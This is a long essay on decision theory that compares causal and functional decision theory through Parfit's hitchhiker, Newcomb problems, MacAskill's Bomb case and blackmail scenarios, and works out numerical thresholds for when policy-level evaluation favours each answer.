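MacAskill proposes applying one standard directly to everything. Under global CDT, the right act, disposition, rule or character is in each case the one whose effects have the highest expected utility. In the prisoner's dilemma, he says, defecting is the right act (assuming the other player would use the money badly), but the right sort of person to be may still be someone who cooperates, for instance if she will face many such dilemmas or if other people can tell what she is like. Similarly, he says that Parfit's hitchhiker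 should become someone who pays, and that when she pays, she acts irrationally from a rational disposition. He doesn't think "rational irrationality" is an accurate name for this, because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

Global CDT explains why someone can accept step 1 without accepting step 4, but it supports a disposition to pay less often than it seems to. Parfit noticed in his argument with Gauthier that being trustworthy is useful while people are making an agreement, but may stop being useful when the time comes to keep it. If someone could break a promise quickly and secretly, it would be best for her to lose her trustworthiness just long enough to do so. Once the hitchhiker has arrived, global CDT therefore favours both keeping the money and being disposed to keep it, unless she will need other people's trust later. MacAskill's conditions about repeated dilemmas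 and reputation matter because, if she meets only one driver and nobody else ever hears about it, being disposed to pay is useful only while she is in the desert.

Under global CDT, the hitchhiker is also irrational in some way whatever she does. If she could become someone who pays but doesn't, that failure is irrational, and if she does become someone who pays, her payment will be irrational. It may seem unfair to require what nobody can do. Parfit thinks the robbery case answers this objection, because the man would have been irrational not to take the drug and can't avoid acting irrationally after taking it. He also argues that a person's dispositions don't excuse her acts, because if only her desires or dispositions prevented her from acting differently, she could have acted differently in the sense that matters to whether her act was rational.

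His other example of this kind is less helpful here. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, and she believes this is irrational because it is worse for her. But she would be even worse off if she cared less about her books, because her work would bore her. Parfit says she can call her long hours irrational without calling herself irrational. He is discussing a theory that judges acts by how well they make the agent's own life go, whereas utility in decision theory represents what the agent prefers. Kate prefers to write better books, so working late may well maximise her expected utility.

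CDT can also recommend much everyday honesty. A commenter on Schwarz's post about binding argued that people face Newcomb-style problems all the time, because others judge their character before trusting them. Someone replied by asking how far the case for FDT relies on overly simple assumptions about utility, since real people care about integrity, their reputation and one another. If cheating the driver would bother the hitchhiker more than losing $1,000, CDT tells her to pay too. We can therefore test whether the best policy makes its acts rational only by considering an agent who doesn't care about such things, and our approval of people who keep their promises may not carry over to her.

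### Rule worship

Critics of rule consequentialism raised a similar objection long before anyone proposed FDT. In 1956 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who defended act utilitarianism, called it "rule worship" to follow a generally useful rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good. If rules matter only because of the good they do, it is hard to see why someone who cares about that good should follow them when they do none. The hitchhiker seems to do something similar if she pays after the ride, since getting the ride was what made her policy valuable.

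Smart's objection is strongest against simple rules with obvious exceptions. A policy, as the word is used here, can include any exception that depends on something the agent observes, so the best policy already contains every exception that raises its total. That is why the walker with the barometer never has to carry an umbrella when she could expect to do better without it. The hitchhiker's policy of paying isn't a crude rule that fits her case badly, because adding the exception "unless I have already arrived" would lower the total by $979,010. The driver would probably notice that she didn't intend to pay after arriving.

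Smart could reply that making the exception does her no harm now that she is in the city. The harm would have come from being *disposed* to make it, and she has already avoided that. FDT's defenders deny that she can separate the two, because they think the driver's judgement and her decision both depend on the output of the same procedure, so a different output would have meant a different judgement. Whether paying is rule worship therefore depends on whether her act has any bearing on the driver's earlier judgement.

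Some rule consequentialists also defend their theory by saying that it doesn't start from a goal of doing as much good as possible, and that we should accept it because it matches our moral convictions better than its rivals do. This defence would be awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, because they present utility as the main reason to accept FDT and admit that some of its recommendations are odd.

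### What to hope for in a daughter

Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that anyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT gives Step 2 only weak support, because what we are pleased to hear is a poor guide to what is rational. In the smoking lesion problem, a parent would be pleased to hear that her daughter had no wish to smoke, since that suggests she doesn't have the lesion, yet FDT still recommends smoking. Likewise, a causal theorist can be pleased to hear that her daughter took only one box in Newcomb's problem, since the daughter is probably now a millionaire, and still think she should have taken both.

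We can avoid this difficulty by asking which theory a parent should *teach* her daughter. If the daughter will later meet predictors who study her carefully, teaching her to take one box will probably make her rich, so even a causal theorist should teach her to do so. But a useful belief need not be true. A patient may recover faster if she overestimates her chances, and her family may be right to encourage her, but her estimate is still too high. Parfit makes this distinction in replying to Gauthier, who claimed that we would be better off accepting his view of rationality. Parfit says that if Gauthier was right about that, we have a practical reason to make ourselves believe the view, but no evidence that it is true.

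Gauthier thought that people can form some useful intentions only if they believe it would be rational to act on them. He supposed that a country might deter a nuclear attack by intending to retaliate, and claimed that its leaders couldn't form this intention if they thought retaliation would be irrational. The hitchhiker may have the same problem, because if she is convinced that paying would be irrational, she expects not to pay and so can't honestly promise to. Believing CDT could therefore lead to her death. Parfit accepts that beliefs about rationality can have such effects, but says that a belief's benefits don't make it true.

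A defender of FDT can reply that a theory of rational choice is unlike a belief about one's health. There is a fact about the patient's chances, whatever anyone gains by believing otherwise. It is less clear what fact a theory of rational choice could get wrong if following it brings an agent more of what she wants than any other theory would. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to think of rationality this way when they write that "utility has primacy". If they are right, the daughter argument is fairly persuasive. But their view is roughly step 2, so the example can't persuade someone who thinks an act's rationality depends on the options open to the agent when she chooses.

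### Would followers of CDT replace it?

The other argument for the inference is Demski's point that followers of CDT, unlike followers of FDT, would often choose a different theory for later problems. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. They report that some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to call a decision procedure rational only if our best theory of rational action endorses it.

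Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection to an earlier argument of this kind by Gauthier. Gauthier started from the ordinary theory of self-interest, observed that it implies we should believe his own theory instead, and concluded that his theory was true. Kagan pointed out that the two theories are incompatible. If the theory of self-interest is true, Gauthier's must be false, and if the theory of self-interest is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe. The same objection applies to CDT and FDT. If CDT is true, FDT is wrong wherever the two disagree about an act, and if CDT is false, the fact that it implies we should adopt FDT is no evidence for FDT.

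The argument avoids Kagan's objection if self-endorsement is a requirement that any correct theory must meet. If CDT doesn't meet it, CDT is incorrect, and the argument never has to assume that CDT is true. But the requirement is open to challenge. Parfit argues that a theory doesn't fail by its own standards just because people who always did what it counts as rational would do badly. Under the theory of self-interest, such people should change if they can. Parfit compares this to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, nobody can blame the doctor. The comparison fits a causal theorist who passed up a chance to commit to one-boxing, but not one who never had the chance or who couldn't change because she believed CDT. For those cases, a defender of CDT has to rely on Parfit's other point, that a harmful belief may still be true.

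No theory could meet the requirement in every possible world. MacAskill mentions a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake. A follower there would have an excellent reason to take a pill that changed her theory before anyone checked. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that, as far as they know, FDT's followers have no reason to abandon it in fair problems. The requirement therefore depends on what they count as fair.

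More importantly, a follower of CDT who could choose any decision procedure would not choose FDT. She evaluates a change by what it would cause, and changing her procedure can't affect forecasts that predictors have already made. Suppose that on Monday she can choose how she will make all her later decisions, and that she will then face two Newcomb problems. The predictor made its forecast for the first on Sunday and will make its forecast for the second on Tuesday, after studying her as she is then. Both forecasts are 99% accurate. Let m be the amount she expects the opaque box in the first problem to contain, which is the same whatever she does on Monday. Under CDT, her options have the following expected values:

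| Procedure chosen on Monday | Sunday's forecast | Tuesday's forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep CDT | m + $1,000 | $11,000 | m + $12,000 |
| Switch to FDT | m | $990,000 | m + $990,000 |
| Take one box only for forecasts that the change can affect | m + $1,000 | $990,000 | m + $991,000 |

She prefers FDT to CDT by $978,000, so Demski is right that she would rather have FDT than keep her current theory. But she prefers the mixed procedure in the last row to FDT by another $1,000. Her preference depends on when the predictor got its information, not when it announced its forecast. If Tuesday's predictor used a brain scan from Sunday, she would want to take both boxes there too.

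*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a programmer can change one program after someone has copied it. If the copy will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so she should make her program defect, as Soares and Fallenstein agree. But if she is writing the program before anyone copies it, she should make it cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too and each will get 2 instead of 1. Soares and Fallenstein conclude from the second case that the program should not follow CDT, but a causal theorist can accept their advice to the programmer in both cases.

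A follower of FDT would do Monday's calculation differently, because she treats Sunday's forecast as depending on her procedure's output. For her, FDT is worth $1,980,000 and the mixed procedure only $1,001,000, so she would keep FDT. But an agent with the mixed procedure might also have no reason to change it, if she keeps judging procedures by how good they looked on Monday. Self-endorsement therefore doesn't favour FDT over the mixed procedure, and Demski himself accepts that FDT may not be the only theory that passes such a test.

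The mixed procedure can look arbitrary. If the agent could have chosen on Saturday, before the predictor studied her, she would have arranged to take one box both times, and it seems odd that whether it is rational to take one box should depend on which day she got to choose. A causal theorist will answer that the date determines what she can still influence, which is hardly arbitrary when someone is deciding what to do. I think the self-replacement argument shows that CDT is often a bad procedure to keep using. But step 4 also requires a reason to count forecasts she can no longer affect in the same way as forecasts she can.

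### Whether the two sides disagree

MacAskill suggests that the two sides are partly answering different questions. Academic decision theorists mostly ask which acts are rational, while FDT's defenders pay more attention to what sort of agent to be and which rules to follow. He thinks global CDT can answer both questions.

This describes much of the argument about daughters and commitments, but FDT's defenders also make claims about acts. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a principle for choosing what to do, and they say that someone looking at two full boxes should leave the thousand. Soares and Fallenstein want to define a process that identifies the best available decision, and they say that nobody could run it. That makes it closer to a criterion of rightness than to a decision procedure. A commenter on MacAskill's essay put the claim in causal terms, saying that the right act is the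 one an agent would perform if she were the agent CDT recommends building. This is a rival criterion for acts, but it must specify when the agent is built, because an agent built after the forecast should take both boxes.

Once we separate the questions, the two sides agree that the hitchhiker does better if she is disposed to pay, and that she should bind herself to pay if she can do so in the desert. They would also give similar advice to someone designing an agent that will meet predictors later. MacAskill expects the best procedure to code into an AI to be much messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on the world and the system's computing resources. A causal theorist can accept this and still want the system to cooperate with copies made of it later.

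Disagreement remains about predictions that nobody can now influence. The designer has to decide whether the agent should take one box when the predictor studied its design before she began work, and the hitchhiker has to decide whether to pay after she has arrived. Giving the word "rational" two meanings, one for acts and one for policies, would not settle either choice. Two advisers who agreed on every figure and used the word in the same way could still disagree about whether the hitchhiker should hand over the $1,000.

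## Acting on the best policy when it is known to fail

A hitchhiker who pays the driver $1,000 has at least had the ride, so her policy worked. But the best policy can also fail, and under policy-level evaluation, an agent should follow it even when she can see that it has failed. MacAskill designed a case called Bomb to show how bad the result can be.

### Two open boxes

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, which will go off if she takes that box and burn her slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, forecast her choice by running a simulation of her, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor made mistakes only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note explaining that the prediction was Right and the bomb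 was therefore in Left.

The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life and knows that she will never meet anyone else or face another choice that somebody has predicted. She therefore cannot benefit later from being someone who takes Left, so even global CDT gives her no reason to be that sort of person now.

CDT and EDT recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left. If the agent's procedure had output Left, the simulation would have taken Left too, the predictor would have put no bomb there, and the agent would have saved $100.

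MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring her should choose the act that brings the most. There are no probabilities to disagree about in such a case. The agent in Bomb knows which box would burn her to death and which would cost her $100.

Some Bayesians would say that people should never be completely certain of what they observe. MacAskill answers that whatever an agent counts as her evidence gets probability 1, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty anyway. The agent can see the bomb in Left, but she doesn't have to be even nearly certain that it is there for Right to be the better act. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing $1 billion, Right is better whenever the probability of a bomb in Left is above one in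 10 million.

The case is still central to the dispute. Bentham's Bulldog used it against FDT in June 2026, under a heading that asked whether you should light yourself on fire "for no benefit". Defenders of FDT would reject that phrase, because they count the $100 that the policy saves in almost every case as a benefit.

Several people who commented on MacAskill's essay pointed out that the hitchhiker also violates Guaranteed Payoffs when she pays, as does anyone who leaves the thousand in the transparent-box problem. Someone who accepts policy-level evaluation has therefore already rejected the principle, and restating it gives her no new reason to change her mind. Bomb is a harder case for her because violating the principle there does her much more harm.

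The bomb case also differs from the hitchhiker's in a way that Guaranteed Payoffs does not capture. The hitchhiker is alive because of her policy, and the person who leaves the thousand has her million, but someone who finds a bomb in Left has gained nothing from her policy of taking Left. Her situation is closer to nuclear deterrence, which Gauthier had discussed and another commenter mentioned. If an attack comes despite the threat to retaliate, the threat has failed, and carrying it out only kills more people. An agent could reject Guaranteed Payoffs because she thinks the hitchhiker should pay, and still doubt that she should keep following a policy that has already failed. Judging policies by the prior ignores this distinction, because it gives the same answer whether or not the policy has worked.

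### How much depends on the numbers

To compare the policies, we need to know what the predictor forecast. Suppose the simulated agent also saw a bomb and a note, so that the forecast was about what the agent would do on finding a bomb in Left. Let B be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. The expected costs are

- Take Left even if it contains a bomb: 10⁻²⁴ × B
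- Take Right if Left contains a bomb: $100

(The second figure is very slightly too high, because the predictor might wrongly leave Left empty.) Taking Left is the better policy only if B is less than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If B is $1 billion, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of a millionth of a billionth of a dollar.

The limit on B depends entirely on how often the predictor makes mistakes.

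| How often the predictor is wrong | Left is the better policy only if burning is less bad than losing about |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | $10,000 |
| 1 time in a million | $100 million |
| 1 time in a trillion | $100 trillion |
| 1 time in a trillion trillion | $10²⁶ |

If the predictor were 99% accurate, as writers usually assume in Newcomb's problem, FDT would tell almost everyone to take Right. It recommends Left in MacAskill's version because his predictor is so reliable that the risk of a horrible death hardly affects the expected utility.

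If an agent considers burning to death worse than losing any amount of money, taking Right is the better policy for her however reliable the predictor is. But she would also have to turn down any sum of money that came with any risk of burning, however small. People who cook on gas stoves to save money on restaurants accept such a risk.

One commenter on MacAskill's essay thought the numbers made the example misleading. The commenter said most people would refuse to press a button that gives them $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although they take much larger risks for much less. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate.

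Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. A policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, and a policy of taking Right when the fine is there costs $99. Once the agent sees the fine, taking Left costs her $1,000 and taking Right costs $100. The best policy is still to take Left, and Guaranteed Payoffs still requires her to take Right. The conflict therefore doesn't depend on the horror of the original case, though that horror may explain why MacAskill finds FDT's answer there much more implausible than anything CDT or EDT recommends. Losing an extra $900 by following a good policy looks odd, but not too odd to defend.

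Nobody could also be as confident in such a story as the stipulated accuracy requires. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argued that an agent unsure of the rules should take Right, because even a tiny doubt makes Left too dangerous. This is correct if the doubt is large enough. Let d be the prior probability that somebody put a bomb in Left regardless of what the agent was going to do. The policy of taking Left then costs a further d × B. If B is $1 billion, Right is the better policy whenever d is above one in 10 million, and a real person in this situation should surely have at least that much doubt.

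If d is only one in a trillion, these doubts add just a tenth of a cent to the cost of taking Left, so Left remains the better policy. But if an agent with this policy sees a bomb, it is a trillion times more likely that somebody put it there regardless of her choice than that the predictor made a mistake. She should be almost certain that the bomb has nothing to do with how she chooses. Under UDT she should still take Left, because UDT keeps the weights she started with.

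### The gambler who has lost

Demski does not find the recommendation bizarre. In his comments on MacAskill's essay, he compares the objector to a gambler who has just lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and complains that it no longer looks rational, even though it was a good bet. Another commenter, Vaniver, makes a similar comparison with people who board a plane that crashes. It would be silly to call them morons for getting on, because we should judge their decision by what they knew at the time.

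Demski's requirement that a decision problem include how agents come to face it also applies here. If the predictor were perfect, nobody disposed to take Left could find a bomb there. We can ask what such a person should do on seeing one only because the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Demski thinks anyone who needs the error rate to set up the problem should also include it in the evaluation. If there were no predictor, just a bomb in Left and a $100 charge for Right, taking Right would be best by his standard too.

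The comparison with gambling has a weakness. A gambler who has lost and passengers on a falling plane made their decisions under uncertainty and can't undo them now. The agent in Bomb has yet to choose, and she can avoid the loss by paying $100.

It is unfair to Demski to compare the agent in Bomb instead to a passenger who sees from the gate that an engine is on fire and boards anyway because planes on that route almost never crash. The best policy for air travel includes an exception for burning engines, which makes no difference to passengers when the engines are fine. An exception for visible bombs would cost the agent $100 almost every time, because the predictor would foresee that she would make it.

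Vaniver described a bet that fits better, a small version of counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin and pays the agent $2 for a correct call if it predicted that she would pay $1 for a wrong one. A policy of paying is worth $0.50 per toss. Suppose she calls heads and the coin lands tails. Like the agent in Bomb, she has lost but hasn't yet paid, and under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep her dollar.

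Anyone who thinks it irrational to pay Omega after tails will also think it irrational to pay the dollar. The comparison shows that Bomb raises no new kind of problem for policy-level evaluation, but it gives no independent reason to take Left. The objector can also agree that the bet was a good one. If she had known about the boxes before the predictor ran the simulation, she would gladly have committed herself to taking Left, and she can admit this while still paying $100 to take Right.

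Demski could answer that the agent was never going to avoid the loss by taking Right. People who take Right on seeing a bomb nearly always see one, so they ordinarily lose the $100. That is true, and it explains why she would have preferred a different policy beforehand. But once she sees the bomb, she has every reason to hope that the predictor was right and she will take Right.

### What the simulation sees

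The sums above assumed that the simulated agent sees a bomb. MacAskill's story leaves this open, as Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, pointed out in a comment on the essay. If the simulated agent instead sees an empty box on the left, it will take Left, because doing so costs nothing. The predictor will then put no bomb there unless she makes a mistake. An agent who does find a bomb can therefore infer that the predictor made a mistake. Taking Right would not have changed the forecast, so UDT recommends Right as well.

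The note creates a related difficulty because, as a commenter on *Critiques of FDT* observed, an agent who reads a forecast can do the opposite. If the agent takes Right whenever the note predicts Left, and Left whenever it predicts Right, a predictor who always truthfully disclosed her forecast would always be wrong. So no predictor can both forecast every possible agent reliably and always disclose the forecast, unless it concerns only what the agent would do on reading a particular note. The commenter also pointed out that policies must cover three situations (no note, a note predicting Left and a note predicting Right), which gives eight policies to compare instead of two. If the predictor very rarely leaves notes and ignores them when making her forecast, the best policy is to take Left when there is no note and Right when a note warns of a bomb.

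The conflict remains only if the simulation sees the bomb and the note. In that case the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. *Critiques of FDT* therefore argues that MacAskill is wrong to describe her as taking Left in the full knowledge that she will burn. If she is the simulation, taking Left harms nobody and saves the real agent $100.

How likely she is to be the simulation depends on which box she expects to take. If she expects to take Left, the real agent will almost certainly find no bomb, so anyone who sees one is almost certainly the simulation. She should then take Left if she cares about the real agent's money. But if she expects to take Right, the simulation and the real agent will both see a bomb, and she might think she is equally likely to be either. Taking Left would then give her an even chance of burning to death, so she should take Right.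 Either expectation gives her reason to choose the box she expects to take, so being unsure whether she is the simulation does not settle which expectation she should have.

Dai raised a different problem, which concerns an agent who cares only about her own instance. She can reason that if she is the simulation, nothing she does matters to her, because the simulation will end as soon as she chooses. If she is the real person, taking Left will burn her to death. So she should take Right if there is any chance she is real.

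UDT can't give her this answer. It assigns utility to whole histories of the world, without marking which person in a history is the agent. Two copies who have observed the same things therefore can't each care only about themselves, and Dai concludes that UDT in effect forces an agent to be altruistic towards her copies. He thinks this is a problem for a theory of human choice, because people plausibly do have self-regarding preferences. He doesn't think it matters for designing AI systems, because he doesn't think it makes sense to give them such preferences.

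Another commenter replied that even a selfish agent would prefer, before opening her eyes, to commit to taking Left. On this view, her preference for Right only shows that she missed a chance to make a useful commitment. On a causal reading, she would have to make the commitment before the predictor ran the simulation. Dai accepted that the commitment would have been useful. But he said the agent could point out that she hadn't made it and that, given her values, taking Right was rational. He didn't know how to answer her without showing that her values were somehow wrong, and the other commenter agreed that taking Right would be rational for her.

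This is a significant concession from the person who proposed UDT, though it covers only agents with a certain kind of preference. The objection can also be made without copies. If the predictor studied the agent's brain without running a simulation, the agent knows she is the real person. The only person who could gain from her taking Left is the version of herself who would have found the box empty, and that version doesn't exist. An agent who cares about what happens to her, not what would have happened to her, has the same reason to take Right.

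### Loyalty to an earlier self

In July 2026, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, a sequence of LessWrong posts, tried to keep FDT's recommendations while giving up the claim that they are rational. It argues that in practice these recommendations come from a more ordinary idea, which it calls "commitment theory". Everyone agrees that it can be useful to commit to an act in advance. The proposal is to make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Decision theory would still be used to judge which acts are rational, and commitment theory to work out what the general commitment requires.

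An agent who has made this commitment doesn't have to claim that taking Left is the rational act, or that her choice affects what a dead predictor did. She can accept Guaranteed Payoffs as a principle about rational acts and take Left anyway, because she won't betray her earlier self. People sometimes keep commitments even when doing so harms them greatly, so it is easier to imagine someone taking Left out of commitment than because of logical dependence.

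An earlier commitment to take Left does not give the agent a reason to take Left if she can still take Right. If the commitment has made her unable to take Right, she has no choice to make, and the objection doesn't arise. Otherwise, she needs a reason to keep a commitment whose only purpose was to stop her from ever facing a bomb. She might value loyalty to her earlier self. If she values it enough to prefer burning to breaking her commitment, CDT also recommends Left, and she doesn't violate Guaranteed Payoffs. But then the payoffs differ from those in MacAskill's case, where burning is much worse for her than paying $100.

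Philosophers discussed this difficulty long before 2026, in the debate about whether a rational agent can be resolute. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that resoluteness can be rational. Some philosophers argue that it may be rational not to reconsider a plan one has made. This is plausible for a dieter who knows that she reasons badly in front of a cake, but the agent in Bomb isn't tempted or confused, and she can reconsider with almost no effort. Other philosophers start by evaluating ways of deliberating instead of acts, and conclude that it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even against one's present preferences. To reach that conclusion, they have to infer the rational act from the best policy, and causal theorists reject that inference in the hitchhiker's case.

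The proposal also has the timing problem that followers of CDT face when they choose a new procedure, since a commitment can't affect earlier forecasts. The proposal's answer is that practically nobody has been predicting our earlier selves accurately enough for this to matter. That is reasonable for everyday life, but the predictor in Bomb is long dead. If the predictor died before the agent made her general commitment, the agent had a reason to include this case in it only if she took into account a forecast she could no longer influence, as FDT does.

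So the proposal mostly restates MacAskill's objection. He asked why it is rational to take Left, and the agent now has to ask why she should keep her commitment. *Decision theory and metaphysics* presents commitment theory only as a starting point. It says that the full view doesn't make sense without certain metaphysical claims, and argues that those claims are true. Someone who doubts them can still accept the practical advice to commit herself early. This advice is most useful to an agent who expects others to predict what she would do and treat her accordingly, as a blackmailer does when deciding whether to send a threat.

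## How policy-level evaluation produces refusal of blackmail

Much of the practical appeal of policy-level evaluation comes from how it handles blackmail. A blackmailer who wants money has little reason to threaten someone who won't pay, so an agent can gain by being disposed to refuse. But once the agent has been threatened, refusing usually leaves it worse off than paying.

### A threat that carries itself out

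Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent, and he has written a program that would publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the agent can stop it, by wiring him $1,000 within 24 hours. The program sends her a letter when it starts. The blackmailer predicts her perfectly, and because publication would hurt him too, he runs the program if and only if he predicts that she would pay on receiving the letter.

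The case adapts one by Soares and Fallenstein, in which a researcher obtains the source code of an AI system that trades stocks. The researcher can release a virus that will crash the stock market and cost them both at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million within a day.

Suppose the agent has received the letter. Paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000. CDT recommends paying, because nothing she does now affects whether the program is running. EDT also recommends paying, because she already knows from the letter that the program is running, so refusing would give her no evidence that it isn't. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning too, so he runs the program against agents who use either theory, and they lose $1,000 each.

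An agent who follows FDT asks what her procedure should output on receiving such a letter. If it outputs "pay", the blackmailer predicts this and runs the program. If it outputs "refuse", he predicts that instead and leaves her alone. The two policies are worth

- Pay on receiving a letter: 1 × −$1,000 + 0 × $0 = −$1,000
- Refuse on receiving a letter: 0 × −$1,000,000 + 1 × $0 = $0

Refusing does better because the chance of receiving a letter depends on the policy. If letters were equally likely under both policies, with probability w, paying would be better by w × $999,000.

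Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of CDT and EDT would pay to bind themselves to refuse. A commitment that took effect before the blackmailer made his prediction would be worth up to $1,000 to them. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent who chooses whole policies can always imitate one who treats her observations as settled, though not always vice versa, so choosing policies should never do worse. This is true if we measure expected utility from before the threat, but a causal theorist who has already received the letter will want to measure it from that point on.

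### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

A perfect predictor never threatens anyone who would refuse, so a policy of refusing costs nothing. Suppose instead that the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Let h be the amount he demands, D the damage if the agent refuses, and ε the probability that he wrongly threatens someone who would refuse. Suppose also, for now, that he threatens everyone who would pay. The expected costs are

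- Pay: h
- Refuse: ε × D

Refusing is the better policy when ε × D is less than h, or ε is less than h/D. In Mechanical Blackmail, h/D is $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1%.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent should refuse if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment with probability 0.0009, or 0.09%, because refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. They also say that she should pay if the chance of error is 0.011%. This looks like a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average, which makes the case for refusing even stronger. They probably meant 0.11%, which gives an average cost of $1,100.

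At an error rate of 0.09%, the policy of refusing is better by $100 on average. An agent who has this policy and gets a letter anyway loses $999,000 more than she would by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that she should refuse even then, when she knows the blackmailer predicted wrongly, just as FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb.

The blackmailer can also make the opposite mistake and leave alone someone who would have paid. If q is the probability that he threatens such a person, a policy of paying costs q × h on average, and refusing is better only when

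ε/q < h/D

The better policy therefore depends on how much less often refusers receive threats than payers do. With ε at 0.09%, paying becomes the better policy in Mechanical Blackmail when q falls below 0.9. If the blackmailer threatens only 80% of the people who would pay, paying costs $800 on average, while refusing still costs $900.

A defender of FDT who discussed blackmail with Schwarz used simpler figures. The victim loses 1 if she pays and 9 if she refuses, and the blackmailer predicts payers and refusers with the same accuracy, a. He therefore threatens payers with probability a and refusers with probability 1 − a. Refusing is better if 9 × (1 − a) is less than a, which requires an accuracy above 90%, and a blackmailer who knew his victim well might be that accurate.

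The formula also bears on a suggestion that a reader called Vic made to Schwarz in March 2020. Schwarz had written that a blackmailer's victim would be better off if she were irrational. Vic thought that only being *considered* irrational would help her. Schwarz agreed that this would help, but thought there was also a sense in which she would do better if she really were irrational. If the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, she can't seem likely to refuse unless she would. But an imperfect predictor can be wrong about her. With the numbers above, someone who would pay, but convinces the blackmailer more than 10% of the time that she wouldn't, does better than someone who really would refuse.

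### One dollar against ruin

In Schwarz's own, more extreme case, a woman has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting how people will react. She is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't discourage other blackmailers. Schwarz says that she would be insane not to pay, and that FDT tells her to refuse.

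Whether FDT tells her to refuse depends on what "extremely reliable" means. If ruin is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. This is a thousand times stricter than the threshold in Mechanical Blackmail. If he wrongly threatens one refuser in 10,000, a policy of refusing costs $100 on average and a policy of paying costs $1, so FDT recommends paying.

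James, the reader who compared decision problems to unit tests, raised this point in October 2022. He thought Schwarz's example relied on a sensible intuition about proportion. Someone facing $100,000 of harm should probably pay $1 to avoid it, but probably not $99,000. FDT can agree with both judgements, as shown by the following thresholds, which assume that the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay.

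| Demand | Damage | Refusing is the better policy if he wrongly threatens fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| $99,000 | $100,000 | 99 refusers in 100 |
| $100 million | $150 million | 2 refusers in 3 |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 refuser in 1,000 |
| $1 | $100,000 | 1 refuser in 100,000 |
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 1 refuser in a million |

Schwarz replied that FDT would still recommend refusing to pay $1 to a possible blackmailer who is accurate enough, though not perfect. He is right, and one such case is enough to support his objection. But people are unlikely to meet a blackmailer like that, and with the ones they do meet, FDT would usually recommend paying the dollar, as Schwarz does.

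Omnizoid's version of the case seems clear about the blackmailer's accuracy. He demands $1, and there is only a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance that he will blackmail someone who wouldn't give in. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn supposes that exposure would cost the victim $1,000,000 and concludes that FDT is right to recommend refusing. On this reading, a policy of refusing costs 10⁻⁹⁴ dollars on average.

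Heighn also noticed that omnizoid's wording can be read as giving the chance that a victim is a refuser, whereas the condition above needs the chance that a refuser becomes a victim. These can be very different. If the blackmailer threatens everyone and only one person in a googol refuses, almost all his victims pay even though he predicts nothing. Heighn says that FDT recommends paying in that case. So a long record of successful threats doesn't show that a blackmailer can tell who will pay, since it may be that nearly everyone pays.

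### What the victim can still choose

Even if a policy of refusing has higher expected utility, Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who has already received the threat. FDT recommends refusing because a person who doesn't pay probably wouldn't have been threatened. But this person has been threatened, and escaping the threat "isn't on the table". Schwarz admits that this is not much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

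In his referee report, Schwarz made a related point that is harder to dismiss. With a perfect predictor, the $0 that FDT assigns to refusing comes entirely from situations in which no letter arrives and the agent has nothing to refuse. FDT thus evaluates the act of refusing only by cases in which nobody performs it. Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to say instead that they were supposing something about FDT's output. This would make the theory easier to state, and would make clear that the $0 is the value of the policy, while the act of refusing costs $1,000,000 whenever someone performs it.

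In a January 2019 comment on Schwarz's post, Artifax answered that FDT's followers do badly only in cases that are impossible or rare. If the blackmailer is infallible, a follower of FDT never gets a letter. If he is reliable but fallible, she may get one, but too rarely for the losses to outweigh what she gains from being left alone. Schwarz replied that he had meant the blackmailer to be fallible, so nothing in his case was impossible. He also rejected average success across a population as a test of a decision theory.

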